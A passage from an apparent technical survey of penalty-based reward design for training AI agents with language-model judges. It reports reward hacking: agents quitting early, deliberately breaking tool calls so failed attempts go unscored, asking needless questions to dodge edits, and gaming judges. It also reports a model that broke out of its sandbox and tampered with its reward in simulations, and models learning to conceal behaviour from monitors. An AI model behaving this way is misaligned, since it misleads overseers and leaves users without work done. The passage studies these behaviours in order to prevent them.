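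F̂ = (F − f) / (d − f)

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a flag counts as 1.12 and a pass as −0.06, so an unflagged action earns a small credit. Over many verdicts, acceptable actions average 0 and unacceptable ones average 1. The 30 acceptable actions in the earlier example would incur no penalty on average, so the agent would have no reason to give up early.

When d is close to f, the division produces very large numbers and makes training unstable. The "forward" correction avoids this by weighting the update for each output, and it needs only the verifier's false-negative rate, which is a judge's false-alarm rate. In a judge's terms, the weight is f after a pass and f − 1 after a flag. Acceptable actions average

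(1 − f) · f + f · (f − 1) = 0

and unacceptable ones average −(d − f), so the update has the right direction as long as J is positive.

Both corrections assume random errors, and neither fixes the two branch tasks. Subtracting f from every verdict adds the same amount to every alternative, as long as the agent takes the same number of actions in each and idling also receives a verdict. Dividing by d − f scales all the differences by the same factor. This moves the limits on λ, but the first task then needs λ above 0.30 and the second needs it below 0.24, so there is still no value that works for both. A single number for f cannot correct a judge that flags one useful action 70% of the time and others 5% of the time.

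If the verdict is the only reward, GRPO's normalisation cancels the correction, just as it cancels λ when outcomes tie. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after normalisation.

The experimental results fit these limits. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a verifier wrongly rejected certain formats. With real verifiers, the two corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In a separate study, where errors in the reference answers matched the model's mistakes, the forward correction failed even when given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against wrong acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger.

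### Learning only from flags

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that many checks are reliable only when they reject. For example, a failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass. GRPO does not account for this difference and raises the probability of outputs that pass, including wrong ones.

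Their method, NOPO, updates the policy only on rejected outputs. Let ρ be the probability of an output under the current policy divided by its probability under the original model. The strength of the push against a rejected output is

(share of the group that passed) × 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

where β is a setting. If every output in the group fails, the first factor is zero and the policy does not change, since the failures do not show what would be better. The second factor weakens the push once an output has become rare. With β = 1, it is 1 at the original probability and 0.18 at a tenth of it.

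For a penalty judge, the weakening limits the damage from false alarms, because the probability of a wrongly flagged action falls more slowly as the action becomes rarer. But the method still suppresses an authorised deletion that the judge flags 70% of the time, and it learns nothing from violations that the judge misses. An action penalty also requires a task reward, which would still encourage a profitable shortcut whenever the judge misses it.

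NOPO depends on trustworthy rejections. Xu and colleagues measured how often rejected outputs were really wrong, and what share of wrong outputs each check rejected:

| Check | Rejections that were right | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests for code | 100% | 82–91% |
| Constraints in logic puzzles | 100% | 35–56% |
| Language model checking mathematics | 96–97% | 9–13% |

The first two checks test only conditions that every correct output meets, so they cannot reject a correct output. The language-model judge can, and its figure of 96–97% comes from a setting in which wrong answers were common. The published shares for Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models, imply that about half of its answers were wrong and that the judge rejected about 0.5% of the correct ones. If only 2% of an agent's actions were unacceptable, about a third of the flags from a judge with the same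 error rates would be correct.

NOPO improved on GRPO by about four points for each model, measured as the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts and averaged over five benchmarks. The clear gains were all on benchmarks where a program checks the answers. On the one benchmark where a language model checks them, NOPO scored 75.3% against GRPO's 74.4% with Qwen3-4B, and 76.5% against 77.0% with Qwen3-8B.

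### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Another approach limits what a wrong score can do. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate scores cancel and the additions sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

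If the final state always has potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every policy, so the scores do not change the ranking of policies, however inaccurate they are. The earlier proof for action penalties, by contrast, required a correct judge.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies this result to a language model that scores an agent's progress towards a subgoal. In a test on a three-state problem, the best policy was the same under all four sets of scores, including an adversarial set with scores up to 20 times as large as the task reward.

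Their proof has a gap where the subgoal changes. Each shaping term compares two states under the current subgoal, so the scores no longer cancel at that point. If finishing one subgoal scores 1 and starting the next scores 0, the agent keeps a bonus for every subgoal it completes. The three-state check has no subgoals, so it cannot reveal this.

The proof also assumes that the last term goes to zero, which is true only if the episode never ends. In the check with Φ = 1 everywhere, the last term was 0.81, so the best return fell from 0.90 to 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. Scoring the next state under the next subgoal and setting the final potential to 0 would fix both problems.

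Even if the proof is sound, the guarantee means this method can't deter inappropriate actions that earn more reward. Suppose the potential starts at 0 and drops to −5 when the agent deletes the colleague's branch. Without discounting, the agent loses 5 at the deletion and gets 5 back when the episode ends and the potential returns to 0. Deleting the branch therefore still earns 0.9, and leaving it alone earns 0.6. If the designer keeps the final potential at −5, the loss is permanent and deters the deletion, but wrong scores can then change the best policy again.

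Potentials are also poorly suited to penalising invalid actions, because a potential depends only on the state and an invalid action usually leaves the state unchanged. The shaping term is then (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero without discounting.

Potential-based shaping is better suited to helping an agent find a good policy sooner. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) builds potentials from a language model's rankings and reports faster learning and higher returns than common baselines, despite significant ranking errors. When the rankings are inconsistent, the resulting rewards carry little information, so they do limited harm. Lin's thesis (2025) extends the method to multiple agents.

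### Appealing the flags

Cai and colleagues estimate their verifier's false-negative rate by using a small language model to re-check a random sample of about 10% of the verifier's rejections. They divide the number of overturned rejections by the sampling rate to estimate the total number of wrong rejections.

For a penalty judge, suppose that 10,000 actions produce 680 flags, as in the earlier example with 2% invalid actions. The trainer appeals 68 of them, and the second judge overturns 49, which suggests about 490 false alarms. If nearly all of the 9,320 unflagged actions are acceptable, then

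f ≈ 490 / (490 + 9,320) ≈ 5%

This number is enough for the forward correction. The 49 overturned flags themselves are more useful, because the designer can sort them by kind of action. If most of them concern merged branches, the errors are systematic, and the designer can fix them by giving the judge each branch's merge status or a clearer rule.

The trainer could also appeal every flag and penalise only those that the second judge upholds. Flags are just 6.8% of the actions in this example, so a slower and more accurate judge might be affordable. Suppose it upholds 95% of correct flags and 20% of false alarms. The rates in the two branch tasks become

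d = 0.855, f′ = 0.01, f = 0.14

The first task now needs a weight above 0.36 and the second a weight below 1.43, so any weight between the two works for both. This repair succeeds where the corrections failed because it changes how often the judge flags one action relative to another.

It succeeds only if the second judge does not share the first one's mistakes. If the second judge upheld 90% of the false alarms on merged branches, f would be 0.63, the upper limit would be 0.32, and again no weight would work. Language models are likely to share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as a panel of judges, were worth about two independent votes. A second judge with different information, such as the repository's merge records, is therefore better than another model with the same prompt.

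The closest training result comes from mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, consulting a small language model whenever a rule rejected an answer raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. They did not report how often the small model wrongly accepted an answer.

Appeals don't reveal misses, because nobody appeals an action that the judge let pass. To estimate the detection rate, the designer also has to check a sample of unflagged actions, which takes far more work. In the example, only about 10 of the 9,320 unflagged actions are misses, so checking 932 of these actions at random would find about one miss.

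## How do agents escape the penalty without doing the task?

An agent can avoid penalties by behaving better, but it may be easier to stop acting, to drop out of the data that the trainer scores, to leave the risky action to someone else, or to produce whatever the judge tends to approve. Training reinforces any of these escapes that happens by chance and scores better than an honest attempt, so the agent doesn't have to plan it.

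Suppose that completing a task earns 1, that an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and incurs N flags on average, and that the escape earns e. Ignoring discounting, the escape pays if

e > p − λN

With e = 0, λ = 0.4 and N = 0.5, the agent gets a higher expected reward from escaping the penalty than from attempting the task whenever its chance of success is below 20%. The incentive to escape is therefore strongest on hard tasks, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

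### Doing nothing or stopping early

An agent that stops at once usually earns 0 and gets no flags. As earlier sections showed, false alarms can make stopping the best choice, and so can heavy penalties, even when correctly applied. If the reward is only the penalty, p drops out of the formula and stopping is always best. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. In their experiment, training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero on every random seed.

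Adding a task reward doesn't help in groups where every attempt fails and only the penalty differs. If three of the coding agent's four attempts work on the bug, make one invalid call each and fail, while the fourth quits immediately, GRPO's usual normalisation gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, which reinforces quitting.

Li and Shi recommend keeping the task reward as the main signal and penalising specific bad actions, never a lack of progress. An agent that loses reward for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by taking no steps. Li and Shi also pair each penalty with a reward for the right action, such as checking a precondition, and start training with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

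On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the penalty did not make the agent passive. It cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The agent's success rate was 9.7%, against 12.2% without the penalty, a difference well within the variation between seeds. With success this rare, the test provides little evidence about whether the penalty would make a more capable agent complete fewer tasks.

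### Leaving the data that gets scored

An agent can avoid the negative reward for failing a task by getting its attempt discarded from training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how this happened at Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, on rewards derived from users' responses. The trainer originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

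Some invented numbers show the incentive. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, so that trying is worth 2p − 1 on average:

| Task | Chance of success | Trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

The trainer gives a discarded call no reward at all, but leaving it out of the update has the same effect as a reward of 0, provided the trainer does not subtract an average for that particular task. If the agent breaks the call with probability q and otherwise tries, each update changes the policy's score for breaking the call by an average of

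α · q(1 − q) · (reward for breaking the call − reward for trying)

With q = 0.1, discarding broken calls raises that score by 0.036α on the hard task and lowers it by 0.054α on the easy one. The agent therefore learns to break calls only where it would probably fail, as Composer did. A trainer that compares several attempts at one task could avoid this by discarding broken calls before averaging, but a real user's request normally gets only one response.

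Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not give the value they used. In the example, −1 is enough because breaking the call is then never better than trying. As with stalling to avoid a loss in *MAGE*, a mild penalty would not be enough. A penalty of −0.2, for example, is still better for the agent than the −0.4 it can expect from trying the hard task.

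Length limits can create the same gap. Some trainers exclude attempts that run past the maximum length, so an agent can avoid a bad score by never finishing. Cursor saw no benefit from this in small-scale tests and kept such attempts when training Composer 2. It also cites another group that found that excluding them made outputs lengthen too quickly.

*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents against written safety criteria, gives every unfinished attempt a fixed reward of −0.5. This removes the advantage of going unscored, but an agent whose expected score is below −0.5 would still get a higher reward by not finishing.

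### Shifting the risky act to someone else

According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer also learned to avoid the penalty more subtly, by asking the user clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it incurred no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the editing rate would have dropped steeply.

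The numbers in this reconstruction are also invented. Suppose an accepted edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. For each of two requests, an immediate edit has a 40% chance of being accepted. One request is clear but hard, so the user's answer to a question doesn't raise that chance. The other is ambiguous, and the user's answer raises the chance to 90%.

| Request | Edit now | Ask and stop | Ask, then edit |
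|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but hard | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Ambiguous | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

On the ambiguous request, the agent scores highest by asking a question and then editing, as the designer intends. On the hard request, it scores highest by asking a pointless question and leaving the user to write the code. Asking never scores below 0, no matter how often the agent does it, so the reward gives it no incentive to return to editing.

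Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Jackson and colleagues do not describe the change. In the example, a charge of 0.3 per question would work:

| Request | Edit now | Ask and stop | Ask, then edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but hard | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Ambiguous | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

Any penalty between 0.2 and 1 would give the same best choices, but a designer would have to exempt questions the agent is required to ask, such as whether it may delete a colleague's branch.

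Cursor's post appears to be the only published account of this escape. The company is describing its own product and reports no controlled comparison, so the post shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

### Producing what the judge likes to see

A judge evaluates the record of an action, so an agent can learn to improve the record without improving the work. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Lean4AgenticRL* when training agents for software and command-line tasks. Their system divides each attempt into stages, such as reproducing a fault or checking a repair, and rewards a stage if it meets its written requirements. A program checks the requirements that it can, and a language model judges the rest. For example, a stage might require the agent to make repeated attempts to fix a fault and test the result. An agent can mislead the judge by running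 the same test several times without trying to fix anything.

Their remedy is a set of rules, which a program applies to every step. The rules flag:

- the third consecutive run of the same command
- a command rerun within a stage when the agent has changed nothing
- commands that do nothing or only wait
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- any step before the last that takes no action

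The checks can only lower the reward, so the agent can't gain extra reward by satisfying them. A flagged step gets −1, unless its reward was already lower. In a successful attempt, a flag lowers the reward for a step in an approved stage from 1.5 to −1. In a failed attempt, a step in a failed stage already gets −1.2, so a flag changes nothing. The stage rewards and the checks apply only when every attempt in a group fails or at least 75% succeed. In other groups, each step receives only the outcome reward.

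Wang and colleagues tested the checks by training a nine-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without them. The agent resolved 56.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, when trained with the checks and 49.4% when trained without them. The agent trained without the checks also repeated commands 66.8% more than the untrained model, while the agent trained with them almost never repeated commands in this way.

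The change in behaviour is strong evidence that the rules stopped this form of gaming. The evidence that they improved results is weaker, because the comparison seems to rest on one training run per setting. The agent trained without the rules still did better than the untrained model, which resolved 44.0%, so gaming the judge did not prevent all learning. The rules would also flag an agent that had a good reason to rerun a test, such as checking whether it fails intermittently.

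Rewards for good actions can lead to similar behaviour, even when a program rather than a language model awards them. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about images and rewarded them for using the tools each image required. Some agents tried one rotation after another to collect the reward, even when the first had already turned the image the right way up. Others kept cropping an image for tiny gains after they had the answer.

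Guo and colleagues penalised an agent for taking too many turns, for reaching a correct answer from an irrelevant part of the image, and for rotating an image that needed no correction. The last is a penalty for an inappropriate action, applied by a rule rather than a language model. Without the three penalties, accuracy on V\*, a test of fine visual detail, fell from 83.7% to 71.2%, below the original model's 74.6%. They removed all three together, so the comparison does not show how much the rotation penalty contributed.

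Large commercial models do this too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a training run in which Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer, apparently because other training tasks had. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model without these habits, and changed the training environments.

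Both habits look like good conduct in moderation. For example, a penalty for claiming more than the record supports could encourage an agent to attach a caveat to every statement, so the judge needs a way to penalise uninformative caveats.

### Faults in the training environments

Anthropic traces much of this behaviour to environments that were open to cheating or impossible to solve without it, which it found contributed disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. This may be because, when p is 0 in the formula at the start of this section, an honest attempt can't earn the task reward, so any escape that avoids the penalties is at least as good.

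By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to environments for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated each one only after fixing it.

In some cases, an automated monitor correctly flagged a faulty environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. A designer could check for the same weakness by having a second person review a sample of dismissed flags.

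Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, to see how much harm such faults could do. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment supports the claim that rewarding cheating can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, but another language model simulated all the tool results, and Anthropic chose the environments for their faults. Anthropic later wrote that this kind of cheating becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

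Training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal a behaviour instead of giving it up. When Anthropic adapted a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, it modified the version for training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The company also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, though it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. Every action penalty trains the agent against its judge, so a drop in flags is weak evidence of better behaviour, and designers need other ways to look for exploits.

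### Predicting exploits before training

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which of a judge's mistakes an agent will exploit first. They reason that training can reinforce a bad output only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. For each type of bad output, they therefore calculate its exposure:

exposure = outputs per training step × share of outputs of this type × share of them that the judge accepts

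Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. The experiment covered 14 known types of empty or meaningless answer that such judges sometimes accept. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each type, sampled 4,000 answers from the model to see how often it produced them, and recorded the exposure scores.

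The original model almost never produced these answers (19 times in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues added examples to its fine-tuning data. They varied the share of each type from 0.3% to 4%, independently of how often the judge accepted it. They counted a type as exploited if its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

| Test | Runs with a first exploit to predict | Exposure predicted it | Acceptance rate alone predicted it |
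|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| One type blocked by a rule | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Only two types added, in small shares | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The first row covers the 12 of the 36 main runs in which exploitation occurred. For the last row, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors, which makes the result more convincing. Their predictions of when exploitation would begin also held in all six runs.

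A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether agents would exploit it. On hard problems, agents exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted the relevant meaningless answers far more often, which its accuracy on ordinary answers did not show.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In GRPO, a rewarded answer gets a larger advantage when few others in its group earn a reward. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and over 60% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

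The predictions are well tested in this narrow setting, but it is very different from an agent with tools. The experiment used one small model and known types of bad answer that the researchers had to plant. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to another type that the judge accepted more often.

For a penalty judge, the corresponding number is the expected count of missed violations of each kind. Take the judge from the previous section that misses 2% of malformed calls and 98% of deletions of colleagues' branches. If 1.9% of the agent's actions are malformed and 0.1% are such deletions, an update with 3,840 actions would contain

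malformed calls: 3,840 × 0.019 × 0.02 ≈ 1.5 misses

branch deletions: 3,840 × 0.001 × 0.98 ≈ 3.8 misses

The deletions are the greater risk, although the agent makes 19 times as many malformed calls. These counts understate the gap in risk because, of the two, only a missed deletion can help the agent pass the test. A designer would therefore also have to consider how much each violation adds to the task reward. Nobody appears to have tested a version of the method that does this.

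### Tracking what the agent does

An agent that successfully escapes the penalty earns more reward, so a designer can't detect the escape from reward alone. The designer can also track how often the agent edits files, asks questions, makes invalid calls, repeats commands, or ends an attempt early. Cursor caught the clarifying questions this way. While training Composer 2, it used the same kind of monitoring and found that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times used no tool except the terminal. Cursor added rewards to correct such behaviours as they appeared.

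An average over all tasks can hide an escape that occurs only on hard ones. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are hard, and an agent that used to break 2% of its calls on every task now breaks 50% on the hard tasks and still 2% on the rest. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 6.8%. A designer should therefore group the counts of broken calls by how often the agent used to succeed on each task. The counts must also include discarded attempts, since those would have contained Composer's broken calls.

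The evidence for this kind of monitoring comes mostly from cases where it worked. No published work appears to measure how many escapes it misses, and it can detect changes only in things somebody chose to count. A change in frequency may also be an improvement. For example, an agent that asks more questions may have learned to recognise ambiguous requests, so somebody has to read examples before changing the reward.

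Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes cheating harder to sustain, because users trying to get work done will object. Their example only partly supports this, since monitoring, rather than user objections, alerted Cursor to the falling editing rate.

### Scoring with a judge kept out of training

A designer can score the agent's behaviour with a second judge whose scores never affect the reward. Because the agent isn't trained to raise these scores, they should stop rising when the agent begins to exploit mistakes specific to the first judge.

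*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family every 20 training steps. A widening gap between the two is the warning sign. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most detailed test. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models from different companies formed a panel that they used only for evaluation. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated, weighted by importance, what share of them the whole panel rejected:

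| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The share could also rise without any gaming, because genuine improvements become rarer as training goes on, so the judge's ordinary errors make up more of the new credits. But results on a separate medical benchmark support the warning. The model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

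Before training, the weaker judge wrongly credited roughly two to four times as many criteria as the stronger one. During training, it wrongly credited about seven times as many. Measuring errors only before training can therefore understate how much worse a weak judge will be during training.

The same method could work for a penalty judge. The designer would take the actions the training judge has recently stopped flagging and count how many the second judge still flags. However, the published tests used written answers, and nobody appears to have reported such a test for penalties on single agent actions.

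Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers became without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The signal could help a designer decide when to stop training, but it does not identify which behaviour has gone wrong.

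A better test of any warning method would use a judge with known faults. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant specific biases in a judge so that they can identify when exploitation begins. They use this setup to study an agent that searches training logs for that point.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but they may share mistakes. A second judge also cannot correct criteria that leave something out. Even with the stronger training judge, judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that assessed overall quality without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Similarly,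 both judges may approve a doctored test if neither one's instructions rule it out.
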